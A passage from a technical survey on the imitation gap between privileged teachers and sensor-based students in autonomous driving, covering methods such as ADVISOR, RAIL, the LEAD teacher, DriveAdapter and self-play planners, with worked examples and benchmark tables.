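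The averages also don't account for a gap in the recordings. The all-seeing teacher has already stopped when the pedestrian steps out, so its data contain no frame in which someone appears in front of a car moving at 8 m/s. A student trained only on those recordings would first encounter that situation in a test. On-policy training would supply such frames, but the labels from before the pedestrian appears would be just as contradictory.

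### Visible cues for a hidden fact

The student averages over the states consistent with everything it observes, including details that should be irrelevant. Suppose half of the vans are white, and in the training data pedestrians stand behind 18% of white vans and 2% of the others, so the overall rate is still 10%. A student trained with squared error then minimizes its expected loss by driving at 6.56 m/s past white vans and 7.84 m/s past the others. Using color as a shortcut lowers the expected loss from 5.76 to 5.35. Color would not have helped if the careful driver had been the teacher, because the presence of a van already determined the label.

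The derivation shows that a perfectly trained student would use the color, but the claim that real driving networks learn such cues when the teacher uses hidden information is an inference. In an earlier draft of the LEAD paper, Nguyen and colleagues state that a student whose teacher reacts to occluded vehicles must associate the reaction with other patterns in its input. They did not test this by changing a suspected pattern and observing the student.

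The nearest reports concern information that the student could have used directly. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues write in *Supplementary Material for LEAD* that the student often learns to brake for the car ahead instead of the light, because most stops at red lights in ordinary CARLA data happen behind other cars. To correct this, they lengthened the red phases and removed the cars in front. In *Supplementary Material for DriveAdapter*, Jia, Gao and colleagues (2023) describe a deadlock in which a car trained by imitation stays at the head of a queue at an intersection because the cars around it are still, while those cars are waiting for it to move. Both accounts are plausible, and they show that a student can learn to respond to a visible cue instead of the real reason for an action, even when nothing is hidden from it.

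### The lighthouse

Averaging does more harm when the student should search for the missing information. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a row of cells numbered from −N to N. The agent starts at 0, and the goal is at one end, chosen at random. The teacher is given the goal's location and moves straight to it, while the student observes only i cells in each direction.

The student has no evidence about the goal's location until an end comes into view. In the training data, the teacher goes left half the time and right half the time from the same observation, so the student learns to step left or right with equal probability. It wanders until it gets within i cells of an end, then heads for the goal.

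The number of steps the student needs grows quickly with distance, because a random walk takes (N − i)² steps on average to get within i steps of an end. With N = 10 and i = 1, the student needs an average of 81 steps to see an end and about 10 more to reach the goal, or 91 in total, while the teacher needs 10. A student that picked a direction, walked until it saw the end and turned round if the goal wasn't there would need 19 on average, but the teacher never demonstrates this search because it doesn't need to search.

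In a two-dimensional version of the task, Weihs and colleagues trained students with various teachers and found that a student did best when its teacher's view was closest to its own.

### Correcting the student with reward

One way to close the gap is to let the student learn from reward wherever imitation cannot work. Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, mixes the two in a single loss:

loss = E [ w(s) · imitation loss + (1 − w(s)) · reward loss ]

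The weight w depends on how well an auxiliary network can predict the teacher's action from the student's observation. It is close to 1 when the prediction succeeds, so the student imitates the teacher, and falls towards 0 when the prediction fails, so the student learns mainly from reward.

Imitating the teacher first and training on reward afterwards, the obvious alternative, fails in a game that Weihs and colleagues constructed. One door opens with a long fixed code and gives a reward of 1. Of three other doors, one gives 2 and the others give −2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always opens the door worth 2 and never enters the code, so the student learns to open one of the three at random, for an average return of −2/3. During training on reward, the student then has to unlearn that habit and find the code by luck.

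ADVISOR did better than imitation alone, reward alone and fixed combinations of the two across 13 tasks in grid worlds, particle simulations and indoor navigation. A rare road hazard would be harder for its simplest version, which compares the auxiliary network with the teacher one state at a time. On the 90% of passes where nobody is behind the van, that network gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.9, so the divergence is only ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.1. Those frames keep nearly their full imitation weight, and imitation still trains the student to drive at 8 m/s. Weihs and colleagues mention a variant that takes the largest divergence over all states that look alike to the student. The student would then learn from reward on every van frame, but this variant is harder to compute.

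Reinforcement learning on camera images also takes a lot of compute. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the plain sequence of imitation followed by reinforcement learning. It keeps the image and language networks frozen and trains only a small policy that corrects the planned path and speed. This still took 64 copies of CARLA on 32 older graphics processors, another eight high-end processors for the policy, 100 million samples and about six days. The driving score on Longest6 v2 rose from 18.43 to 39.89. Reward training also corrects the compounding errors of ordinary imitation, so the gain does not measure the imitation gap.

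*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that doesn't need a reward signal. In its example, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold lies behind the other. The reward is 10 for finding the gold, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening at the doors. The expert knows where the gold is, so it never listens. An imitator picks a door at random and averages −45, while an agent that listens first gets 9, assuming perfect hearing and no discounting.

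Vuorio and colleagues' method infers from the demonstrations which rewards the expert was probably pursuing, then computes the best policy for an agent that does not know the hidden fact. The expert never listens in the demonstrations, so the penalty for listening cannot be inferred from them, and a person has to supply it as a prior assumption. Similarly, someone would have to specify how bad it is to drive slowly past the van. The method also needs a simulator for training and a known set of features from which to build the reward. Vuorio and colleagues did not test it on driving.

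### Training a teacher that the student can copy

The gap can also be closed from the other side, by changing the teacher. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, start from a known bound on the student's loss of performance:

J_T − J_S ≤ [ 2√2 · r_max / (1 − γ)² ] · √ε

J_T and J_S are the expected returns of teacher and student, r_max is the largest possible reward, γ is the discount on future reward, and ε is an upper limit on the average KL divergence between their actions. With γ = 0.99, the divisor alone multiplies the error by 10,000, so the bound is far too loose to predict a score, but it still suggests reducing the divergence. Messikommer and colleagues subtract the divergence from the teacher's reward, so the teacher learns to avoid places where the student could not imitate it.

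In the maze, the teacher can tell a safe path from lava, but the student cannot. An ordinary teacher takes the short path through the lava field, while the penalised teacher walks around the field, a route its student can copy. In a flight task, the teacher learned to point the drone's camera forward, which let the student see the obstacles.

This method requires training the teacher and student together on paired observations. Messikommer and colleagues avoid rendering images at every step by training a third network to predict the student's actions from the teacher's input. The penalty also conflicts with the task objective. When Mammadov and colleagues tried the method on a simulated running task, the teacher's return fell from 2,187 to 963.

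RAIL, which Mammadov and colleagues published in November 2026, restricts the teacher's input rather than changing the reward. Separate networks encode the teacher's and the student's observations as vectors. Training pulls together the two vectors from the same moment and pushes apart vectors from different moments. Information that only the teacher has does not help with this matching, so the vectors tend to lose it. A policy then learns from reward on the teacher's vectors, and the student runs the same policy on its own vectors.

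The tasks used to compare student success rates include Corners, TunnelVision and CollectHealth. In Corners, only the teacher is told which corner of a grid holds the target. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees all the neighboring cells, while the student sees three and has to turn to see the rest. CollectHealth has larger observations and requires the agent to collect the right kind of object.

| How the student learned | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
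|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Copying on-policy (DAgger) | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Student-Informed Teacher Training | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| RAIL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Reward only, no teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

In Corners, plain copying succeeded about as often as guessing one of the four corners would. On-policy training barely helped in the two grid tasks, as the derivation predicts, because it adds states without removing the contradiction in the labels. In both grids, the student would have done better without a teacher. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the same information as the teacher, every imitation method matched or approached the teacher's performance, which is good evidence that the missing information caused the failures.

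RAIL works only if the reward cannot alter the encoders. When Mammadov and colleagues let the reward alter them, the Corners teacher still succeeded every time, but its student's success rate fell to 0.28 because private information had got back into the vectors. They do not guarantee that a student can fully copy the restricted teacher, and none of their tasks involves driving. RAIL also requires matching student observations while the teacher trains. In CARLA that would mean rendering camera images throughout training, and one of the main reasons to train a teacher on maps is to avoid this.

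### LEAD and a teacher with a restricted view

Student-Informed Teacher Training and RAIL both work only with a teacher that learns. PDM-Lite follows hand-written rules, so Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the rules. They named both the new teacher and the dataset recorded with it LEAD.

They distinguish two ways in which the old teacher knew more about the scene than the student. Visibility asymmetry means the teacher acts on parts of the scene the student's sensors do not cover. Uncertainty asymmetry means the teacher acts on exact speeds and accelerations that the student can only estimate. Both cause the same averaging problem. For example, two oncoming cars at 13 and 15 m/s may look alike to the student, while the teacher turns in front of one and waits for the other.

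The main changes, as the paper and its supplement describe them, were these:

| Situation | PDM-Lite | LEAD teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Road users outside the camera's view or hidden | reacts to them | ignores them until the camera shows them |
| Traffic lights | sometimes stops too close to see the light | uses only lights in the camera's view and stops further back |
| Speed limit | follows the posted limit | also keeps to the second-highest speed among nearby road users |
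| Blocked views at junctions, rows of parked cars | keeps its speed | slows down |
| Rain, fog or darkness | keeps its speed | slows down |
| Pedestrians | brakes for a predicted collision | stops once enough pixels of a moving pedestrian are visible |
| Emergency vehicles | slows slightly, using exact positions | stops fully once the sensors register one clearly |
| Turns across oncoming traffic | checks for collisions with exact boxes | doubles each box in length, width and height |

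The LEAD teacher uses simulated cameras that label each pixel with an object and a distance. It counts the visible pixels of each road user to decide whether the student could see it. These labels are still privileged information, but here they are used to limit what the teacher acts on. This method slows recording to 182 milliseconds per frame, compared with 124 for PDM-Lite.

Nguyen and colleagues report that the teacher lowers its target speed by at most 1.75 m/s, so on a 30 km/h street it still aims for at least 23.7 km/h. Like the careful driver beside the van, the teacher slows because its view is blocked, whether or not anyone is hidden there.

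Nguyen and colleagues then recorded the same amount of new data on the same routes and used it to train an unchanged student, TransFuser++, which they call TransFuser v5. Averaged over three training runs, its driving score on Longest6 v2 rose from 22.51 to 34.05. On Bench2Drive it rose from 83.56 to 84.94. The two teachers score almost the same, at 73 each on Longest6 v2 and 97.0 and 96.8 on Bench2Drive, so a higher-scoring teacher does not explain the gain.

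This is the best evidence so far that changing what a driving teacher reacts to can improve its student. But the changes were all tested together, and some have little to do with hidden information. Slower driving in the dark, for example, may well prevent collisions whoever is driving. To isolate the effect of visibility, an experimenter would have to hide the occluded objects from the teacher and change nothing else.

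### Why the gains differ

The gain is 11.5 points on one benchmark and 1.4 on the other. Route length is an obvious possible explanation, because multiplied penalties lower scores more on long routes, as *BLUE* (2026) also notes.

The earlier draft by Nguyen and colleagues contains enough detail for a rough estimate of this effect. On Longest6 v2, the new data cut the student's collisions with vehicles from 1.37 to 0.65 per kilometre and its red-light violations from 0.58 to 0.05. Pedestrian collisions fell from 0.05 to 0.02, collisions with fixed objects from 0.46 to 0.33 and stop-sign violations from 0.18 to 0.05. If infractions of type j occur independently at a constant rate r_j and each multiplies the score by p_j, the expected penalty factor over L kilometres is

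exp( − L · Σ r_j · (1 − p_j) )

With CARLA's penalties, the sum falls from 0.94 to 0.41 per kilometre. Over 2 km the factor rises from 0.15 to 0.44, a gain of 29 points for a car that finishes the route. Over 150 m it rises from 0.87 to 0.94, a gain of 7. The same improvement in driving therefore gains about four times as many points on the longer route.

The measured gains differ by a factor of eight, so length probably doesn't explain all of the difference. Both gains are also smaller than estimated. On Longest6 v2, the gain was smaller partly because the student did not finish its routes. Average completion was 71% before the change and 63% after it, although both figures vary a lot between runs. The whole gain came from fewer infractions.

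On Bench2Drive, the student's remaining failures more likely had other causes. Many of the benchmark's scenarios require the car to leave its lane to get around an obstacle. When Nguyen and colleagues next changed how the student receives its route guidance, its Bench2Drive score rose by 4.4 points, three times the gain from the new teacher. Its Longest6 v2 score rose by 8.1 points, less than the gain from the new teacher.

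Hidden pedestrians contributed little to either result, at least directly. Pedestrian collisions were already rare, and most of the estimated reduction in penalties comes from fewer vehicle collisions and red-light violations. The teacher's new stopping position, which keeps the signal in view, may explain the drop in red-light violations, but nobody has tested that change alone.

### TransFuser v6 and its teacher

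The final student, TransFuser v6, combines the new teacher with several other changes. The supplement gives the driving score after each addition.

| Student after each change | Bench2Drive DS | Longest6 v2 DS |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser v5 on PDM-Lite's data | 83.56 | 22.51 |
| LEAD teacher | 84.94 | 34.05 |
| New route guidance | 89.29 | 42.13 |
| Radar | 90.01 | 42.60 |
| Larger and more varied dataset, smaller image network | 94.01 | 50.01 |
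| Tuned controller | 94.72 | 57.74 |
| Larger image network (final version) | 95.28 | 62.92 |

The new teacher accounts for 12% of the total improvement on Bench2Drive and 29% on Longest6 v2. These shares depend on the order of the steps, and all the later steps used the LEAD teacher's data.

With the smaller image network, adding lidar to the cameras also raised TransFuser v6's scores, from 91.6 to 94.7 on Bench2Drive and from 43 to 52 on Longest6 v2. The published system has three hand-written aids, including a rule for slowing at stop signs. Without them it still scored 94.4 on Bench2Drive and 62 on Longest6 v2, so the results do not depend on those rules.

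| Driver | Bench2Drive DS | Bench2Drive success rate | Longest6 v2 DS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser v6 | 95.2 | 86.8% | 62 |
| LEAD teacher | 96.8 | 96.6% | 73 |

TransFuser v6 even drives slightly better on Bench2Drive than Think2Drive, which reads ground truth. It trails its own teacher by only 1.6 points of driving score, but by almost 10 points of success rate. An infraction's penalty multiplies the whole driving score wherever it happens. A late infraction lowers the score less than an early one only if it stops the car, because the car has already covered most of the route. Nguyen and colleagues are therefore not quite right when they explain the discrepancy by saying that an infraction near the end of a short route lowers the score little once the car has covered most of the distance.

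A better explanation, based on the averages, may be that the student fails more often than the teacher but loses fewer points each time. If every successful route scores 100, the student, TransFuser v6, loses an average of 4.8 points per route and fails 13.2% of routes, so it loses about 36 points per failure. That is close to the 40 points lost for a single collision with a vehicle, and most of its failures leave it with more than half of the score. The teacher loses an average of 3.2 points per route but fails only 3.4% of routes, so it loses about 94 points per failure. It scores almost nothing on those routes, as a car would if it got stuck early.

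TransFuser v6 succeeds on 40% of Bench2Drive's tests of giving way, the same as v5, while its success rate for overtaking rose from 58% to 98%. The best version still has no rear camera, which would explain failures to yield to emergency vehicles. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap between student and teacher to the general limits of imitation, such as compounding errors, and suggest trying on-policy or reward training next.

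*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) builds on the same data. It describes a module for choosing speeds that raised the scores of two older policies trained on Think2Drive's driving by about 30 points, but lowered TransFuser v6's score from 94.70 to 92.30. The paper attributes this contrast to one teacher's speed labels being more ambiguous than the other's, though the policies also differ in other ways.

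In *DRIFT* (November 2026), Aghajanzadeh, Wong and colleagues report the highest Bench2Drive result so far. They trained a similar sensor-based policy on the LEAD data and added a small language model that describes the scene and explains the car's action. The policy reached 97.03 DS, level with the LEAD teacher's 96.8, but its success rate was 89.39%, so it still fails about three times as many routes as the teacher.

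## Planners trained on perfect maps and object lists

Researchers could keep the teacher as the driver and train a perception model to predict the map that the teacher takes as input, instead of training a student. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2023) tried this in *DriveAdapter* with Roach, the teacher that learned from reward, and the combined system drove much worse than ordinary students.

Researchers usually call a policy a planner if its input is a map or a list of objects instead of sensor readings. In simulation that input can be ground truth, but on a real car a perception system has to estimate it, so the planner receives inputs unlike any in its training.

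### Maps that never occurred in training

Training constrains a network's output only on inputs similar to the training data. The network still produces an output for other inputs, but training doesn't determine what that output is.

Suppose a planner reads four cells of its own lane, each 5 m long, and one cell for the traffic light. A vehicle cell is 1 if a car is there and 0 if not. The light cell uses Roach's values, which Jia and colleagues give as 0.3137 for green, 0.6667 for yellow and 1 for red. Let m be the largest of the four vehicle values. All three planners below stop at a red light. At a green light they differ:

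- Planner A drives at 8 × (1 − m) m/s.
- Planner B drives at 8 m/s unless m is above 0.9, in which case it stops.
- Planner C stops unless m is below 0.1, in which case it drives at 8 m/s.

| Situation and map | Vehicle cells, nearest first | Light cell | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead, green light, exact map | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same scene, car smeared over two cells | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.31 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
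| Same scene, car missing | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.31 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Empty road, red light, exact map | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same scene, light cell wrong | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.31 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The three planners always choose the same speed on exact maps, so training on those maps gives no reason to prefer one planner over another. On the smeared map they choose three different speeds, and a network trained on exact maps could behave like any of them or like none.

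A map with a missing car or a wrong light cell can be identical to the map of an empty road with a green light. A planner that reads only this map has to either drive on or stop on every empty road. Training on smeared maps could teach a planner to handle them, but handling a false map that looks normal takes better perception, or at least a memory of earlier frames.

Roach receives vehicle positions from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds ago, so flickering predictions can also create false motion. If the perception model places a parked car 1 m closer than it did half a second earlier, the car appears to approach at 2 m/s.

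### Roach on a predicted map

Jia and colleagues gave their perception model four cameras and a lidar. BEVFusion, an established network, combined the sensor features on a top-down grid, and Mask2Former, another established network, labelled the cells. The model had to predict 23 kinds of cell, including past positions and each traffic-light color. Jia and colleagues drew the intended route onto the map directly because the benchmark supplies it.

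On unfamiliar scenes, the mean intersection over union was 0.35. For each class, this measure divides the area where the prediction and the truth overlap by the total area they cover, then averages the results across classes. A 4.5 m car predicted about 2.2 m too far forward would score about 0.35. The average does not show which classes were worst, but Jia and colleagues describe blurred and incomplete vehicles and lanes, and traffic lights that were sometimes the wrong color.

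Roach was tested on Town05 Long, a set of long routes in a town absent from the perception model's training data. For comparison, LAV and TransFuser are sensor-based policies trained by imitation.

| Driver | Input | DS |
|---|---|---|
| Roach with hand-written safety rules | exact map | 87.0 |
| Roach | exact map | 74.2 |
| LAV | camera and lidar | 46.5 |
| TransFuser | camera and lidar | 31.0 |
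| Roach | predicted map | 8.9 |

With the predicted map, Roach still completed 93.2% of each route on average, probably because the route on its map was exact. Its average penalty factor was only 0.09, about what a car would get for running seven red lights or hitting five vehicles.

### Adapters between perception and planning

DriveAdapter keeps Roach's weights frozen and inserts small trainable networks, called adapters, between its layers. Let H₀ be the predicted map and F the perception model's raw features, the grid of numbers from which it computes that map. At each layer i,

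H′ᵢ₋₁ = Adapterᵢ₋₁(Hᵢ₋₁, Fᵢ₋₁)

Hᵢ = Roachᵢ(H′ᵢ₋₁)

where Fᵢ₋₁ is F at the resolution of that layer. The first adapter corrects the predicted map, Roach's first layer processes the correction, the next adapter corrects the output of that layer, and so on up to the layer that outputs the action. Each adapter learns to reproduce the features that Roach computes at the same point from the exact map. Errors that survive one correction can therefore still disappear at the next.

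Roach makes mistakes, which is why the safety rules improve it so much. A second loss compares the final action with the combined decision of Roach and the rules. Jia and colleagues switched off the feature matching in frames where the rules overruled Roach, because Roach's features had led to the wrong decision.

DriveAdapter reached 61.7 DS on Town05 Long and 59.4 on Longest6. Adding an output that predicts a trajectory raised these scores to 65.9 and 62.0. With ten times as much data, they rose to 71.9 and 71.4, mostly because the perception model detected red lights better. But the larger dataset also included Town05, so some of that gain may come from training on the town's streets.

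Keeping Roach as the driver, as DriveAdapter does, has no clear advantage over good imitation. ThinkTwice, a student trained by imitation, scored 65.0 on Town05 Long with the smaller amount of data, almost as high as DriveAdapter with its additional output.

Jia and colleagues also removed or changed the parts of DriveAdapter one at a time, again on Town05 Long:

| Version | DS | Route completion | Penalty factor |
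|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 61.7 | 92.3% | 0.69 |
| No feature matching | 45.4 | 69.1% | 0.66 |
| Feature matching even where the rules overruled Roach | 56.9 | 85.4% | 0.65 |
| No loss on the final action | 47.1 | 90.5% | 0.52 |
| Adapters in the early layers only | 47.2 | 93.9% | 0.47 |
| Adapters in the late layers only | 54.3 | 79.9% | 0.69 |
| Adapters without the raw features | 34.8 | 82.3% | 0.43 |
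| Roach's weights trainable | 49.0 | 73.2% | 0.72 |

Without feature matching, the adapters learned only from actions, much like an ordinary student, and the car got stuck more often. Making Roach's weights trainable lowered the score by 12.7 points. Jia and colleagues attribute this drop to forgetting, because training on a dataset of 189,000 frames overwrote what Roach had learned from millions of steps of practice.

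Jia and colleagues also tried skipping the map. They trained a perception model without adapters to predict the features at one of Roach's deeper layers, which Roach's remaining layers then processed. The score rose from 8.9 when the model predicted the map to 16.0 at the second layer, 19.0 at the fourth, 36.9 at the sixth, and 39.0 just after the layers that process the grid. They suggest that the score rose because errors had fewer layers in which to accumulate. Another possible reason is that deeper features contain less information that Roach does not use, so fewer of the errors matter.

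### Was the perception simply too poor?

The 8.9 has two possible explanations. The predicted maps may have differed so much from Roach's training maps that Roach could not use them properly, although a planner trained on predicted maps would have driven well. Or the predicted maps may have lacked so much information that no planner could have driven well with them.

The adapters without raw features offer the best evidence on this. Like Roach, they had only the predicted map, but they scored 34.8 where Roach scored 8.9. If the predicted maps were equally good in both tests, they contained a good deal of information that Roach could not use. Some of the gain may instead come from the safety rules, because the adapters also learned from the rules' decisions, and those rules raised Roach's score by 13 points on exact maps.

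Poor perception also mattered. Restoring the raw features raised the score from 34.8 to 61.7, so the sensors had captured useful information that the predicted map had lost. Both explanations are therefore partly right, and neither clearly outweighs the other on these figures.

An older experiment, in an appendix to *Learning by cheating*, avoided the mismatch between exact maps in training and predicted maps in testing. Chen and colleagues trained one network to predict their seven-channel map from a camera image, froze it, and then trained a planner on its predictions. The planner completed only 30% to 39% of the routes on the CoRL2017 navigation task, depending on the town and weather, while their camera-based student completed all of them.

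Chen and colleagues found that the predicted maps were quite good on recorded data, including held-out recordings. But during the tests, small departures from the expert's usual position produced wrong maps. They recorded a second dataset with the expert pushed off course in 20% of the frames, and success rose to 58–65%. Perception can thus have a mismatch between training and driving even if the planner has none.

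However, the comparison with 100% favors the student and does not show that predicting a map is inherently worse than copying a teacher. Without on-policy training and all-command supervision, the student completed only 16% of the routes in the unfamiliar town and weather, while the planner on predicted maps completed 32% even before the additional recordings.

A proper control would use one perception model, one planner architecture and the same amount of driving practice throughout. It would need four results:

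| | Tested on exact maps | Tested on predicted maps |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on exact maps** | Does the planner work at all? | How much does it lose? |
| **Trained on predicted maps** | Does it still drive well when perception is perfect? | How much can a planner get out of these maps? |

If both planners failed on predicted maps, the cause would be perception. If only the planner trained on exact maps failed, the cause would be the mismatch between its training and test maps. Jia and colleagues report the two results in the top row, 74.2 and 8.9. Chen and colleagues report a result for the lower right cell, but they used an easier benchmark and a different camera setup, planner and measure of success. Repeating the test at several levels of map quality would also show how good perception must be for an unchanged planner to be usable.

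The form of the input probably matters too. Jia and colleagues list a Longest6 score of 57.7 for the original PlanT, a planner that reads object boxes, when a perception system supplied the boxes. TransFuser scored 56.7. A detector outputs complete boxes rather than half-filled cells, so its errors look more like the planner's usual input. It can still miss an object or put a box in the wrong place, which makes the list wrong even though it looks normal to the planner.

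### Planning for errors in perception

A planner can also practise with imperfect inputs without running a perception system at all. The designer takes the true state and adds errors with realistic statistics, which researchers call a perception error model. In the notation of Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*,

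PEM(W) = W + ε

where W is the true state of the surroundings and ε is the error. They observe that most work on learned driving policies assumes ideal perception.

Their own system is a cruise control that follows the car ahead. Its measurements contain random noise, and detections come and go according to a Markov chain, a process that switches between states at fixed average rates. They derive a condition under which the average squared error in following the car ahead stays bounded.

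A simplified case shows what the condition requires. Suppose the error shrinks at rate k while the system detects the car ahead and grows at rate g while it does not. The system loses the car at rate λ and finds it again at rate μ, so an average outage lasts 1/μ seconds. With a single error variable, Yan and colleagues' condition reduces to

μ > g · (2 + λ/k)

With k = 1 and g = 0.5 per second, a system that loses the car every 5 seconds on average (λ = 0.2) needs μ above 1.1, so its outages must average less than about 0.9 seconds. With μ = 1.2, it meets the condition and detects the car 86% of the time. If λ and μ are both ten times smaller (λ = 0.02 and μ = 0.12), the system still detects the car 86% of the time, but its outages average more than 8 seconds and it fails the condition by a wide margin.

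Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a planner can cope with perception errors, and so is an overlap of 0.35. Losing sight of a car for several seconds can cause a crash, even if losing it in every tenth frame is only a minor problem.

Yan and colleagues' controller can use a different setting for each state of the Markov chain, which assumes that it can tell when a detection is missing. That assumption is reasonable for a car the system has been tracking, but not for a pedestrian it has never detected, because it has no earlier detections to suggest that one is missing. The method also treats the motion as linear, and the tests cover only cruise control, so it is far from a planner for city streets.

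### Reinforcement learning at large scale

Much more practice might make a planner robust in general, including to bad maps. CaRL, the planner of Jaeger and colleagues, tests the amount of practice without changing the quality of the input. It learns from exact bird's-eye-view maps, with a reward at each step of

reward = (share of the route just completed) × (soft penalties) − (final penalty)

The soft penalties are factors between 0 and 1 for faults such as speeding. A collision or any other major infraction ends the drive. The total progress on a route is fixed, so this reward removes Roach's incentive to wait at green lights.

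The simpler reward also made larger training runs possible. When Jaeger and colleagues increased the number of samples per update from 256 to 1,024, Roach's reward produced a policy that hardly drove, and its DS on Longest6 v2 fell from 34 to 2. With the new reward, the DS rose from 21 to 38. Training on 300 million samples, 30 times as many as Roach was trained on, raised it to 64.

Jaeger and colleagues write that a perception system could realistically predict CaRL's inputs, though less accurately, and they leave transfer to real cars for later work. The CARLA training doesn't prepare CaRL for those less accurate inputs, because even with thirty times as many maps, all of them are exact.

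GIGAFLOW operates at a larger scale and uses more realistic inputs. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a planner by letting copies of it drive among one another for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. The simulator added noise to each car's own state and movements, and hid parts of the road and some other road users. Each car received the positions and speeds of its neighbours but not their accelerations, destinations or driving styles.

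Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the planner without further training on nuPlan and Waymax, two simulators built from recordings of real traffic. Automatic labelling tools produced the maps and objects, so the inputs had missing or wrong traffic lights, occlusions, and obstacles that appeared at the last moment. The planner had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and outscored the previous best planners on both. They judged only five of the Waymax collisions to be avoidable and the planner's fault. In most of the others, simulated traffic swerved into the car or the scenario began with a collision.

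This is good evidence that a planner can tolerate some input errors without being trained on those exact errors. It does not show that the added noise was responsible, because GIGAFLOW also greatly varied the maps, vehicles and driving styles. Labelling tools that work on recordings can also use later frames to correct earlier ones, which a car on the road cannot do. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that their work largely abstracts perception away and that a real system would need to model it much more closely.

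The planner's figure of more than 3 million km between incidents was measured in GIGAFLOW itself, with less noise and with every car set to drive safely, so it is weak evidence of how the planner handles imperfect perception. The training is also not easy to reproduce. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt with open-source software whose models did not match the original.

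Two projects replace the object list with images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) presents Gigapixel, a fast simulator that draws simple pictures, and argues that a policy can learn robust driving without photorealistic ones. Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy called Alberti entirely on such pictures, for about 35 million km. The pictures do not show a car behind a wall. Their paper, *Pictura*, reports that Alberti slows where its view ends and speeds up once the road is clear, as a careful driver does beside a parked van.

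Yin and colleagues compared Alberti with a planner that reads exact object lists, including hidden cars. Both used the same reward and, except for the scene encoder, the same network. Alberti drove almost as well as the other planner on the training maps and better on road layouts from Waymo's recordings. Alberti therefore didn't need hidden information to drive well here, and relying on it may have hurt the other planner on new roads. The difference could also come from the input format, since Alberti reads images instead of lists.

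Alberti's pictures still contain no perception errors. The simulator draws each visible car in the right place, as a box whose color marks its type and orientation. A policy trained on these pictures learns to handle occlusion, but not detection errors such as mistaking a cyclist for a signpost.

### Shortcuts despite perfect perception

A planner with exact input may still respond to the wrong things. PlanT 2.0 is useful for testing this because it reads a list of exact boxes that an experimenter can move or delete one at a time. Gerstenecker and colleagues did this with a construction site, which in CARLA consists of a warning sign with traffic cones behind it.

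They first moved the site out of the car's lane, once to the opposite lane and once to the right. The planner swerved as if its lane were still blocked. Then they put the site back and removed only the cones. The warning sign still blocked the lane, but the planner drove straight at it.

Together these edits come close to an ideal test for a shortcut, because they separate the cones from any obstruction that would justify swerving. The planner has learned to respond to cones, wherever they stand, instead of to an obstruction. The published examples are single scenes, so they show that the shortcut exists but not how often it causes a crash.

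The training data made this shortcut easy to learn. PlanT 2.0's input includes static objects only from construction scenarios, so during training a cone on the list nearly always meant a blocked lane ahead. The planner received exact coordinates for every cone but hardly needed them.

In another test, the car waits behind an obstacle to overtake while traffic approaches in the other lane. Gerstenecker and colleagues left the traffic unchanged and rotated the planner's own car. At about 10 to 15 degrees, in all four scenes they tried, the planner switched from waiting to planning to drive at normal speed into the oncoming traffic. PDM-Lite, the teacher, pulls out only when the road is clear, so in the training data a turned car always meant a clear road. The training had included slightly rotated positions to prevent this kind of habit, but they only reduced the effect.

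A third test changed the speed limit while a pedestrian crossed the road. As the limit rose from 50 to 120 km/h, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. Gerstenecker and colleagues believe that PlanT 2.0, which does not receive its own speed, infers it from the limit and plans the braking distance to match. They had left the speed out because including it led to a different confusion between cause and effect and lowered the score.

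Some of PlanT 2.0's input also goes beyond perception. Its object list includes a pedestrian only while they are moving, and a traffic light only if it is red or yellow and applies to the car. A perception system would have to work out which light governs which lane before it could produce such a list, but PlanT 2.0 is given this information. Jia and colleagues found that DriveAdapter sometimes ran red lights because the relevant light was small and hard to make out in the image.

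PlanT 2.0 did not need the road map to score well on Bench2Drive. It scored 93.3 DS without the map and 92.4 with it, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Gerstenecker and colleagues kept the map anyway because they doubted that a planner that didn't know the road layout could handle realistic traffic. They also expect sensor-based policies trained on the same data to have similar shortcuts, since most of the faults come from the scenarios and the teacher. That is plausible, but their experiments changed only object lists, and a camera image of a construction site offers many more cues than a row of cones.

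## Exact route points as a substitute for perception

PlanT 2.0 takes ground truth as its declared input. Sensor-based policies also receive a little ground truth while they drive, because a benchmark has to specify their route. CARLA gives every entrant the route as a list of positions, each paired with one of six commands, such as turning left at the intersection or moving one lane to the right. According to CARLA Leaderboard's *Get started with Leaderboard 2.1*, the policy's software can read these positions as latitude and longitude or in the simulator's coordinates.

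A command only indicates a direction. A target point lies in the centre of the lane the car should be in, so it also gives the lane's location, which a driver would normally find out by looking.

### The geometry of a target point

Suppose the lane is straight, and the car is e metres to the left of its centre and turned to the left by a small angle ψ, measured in radians. If the next target point is D metres further along the lane, then from the car's position it lies about

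y = e + D · ψ

metres to the right. When the car is parallel to the road, y is simply its distance from the lane centre. A car that is 1 m off centre with a target point 10 m ahead can steer 5.7 degrees to the right and be back in the middle of the lane when it reaches the point. It doesn't need a camera for this.

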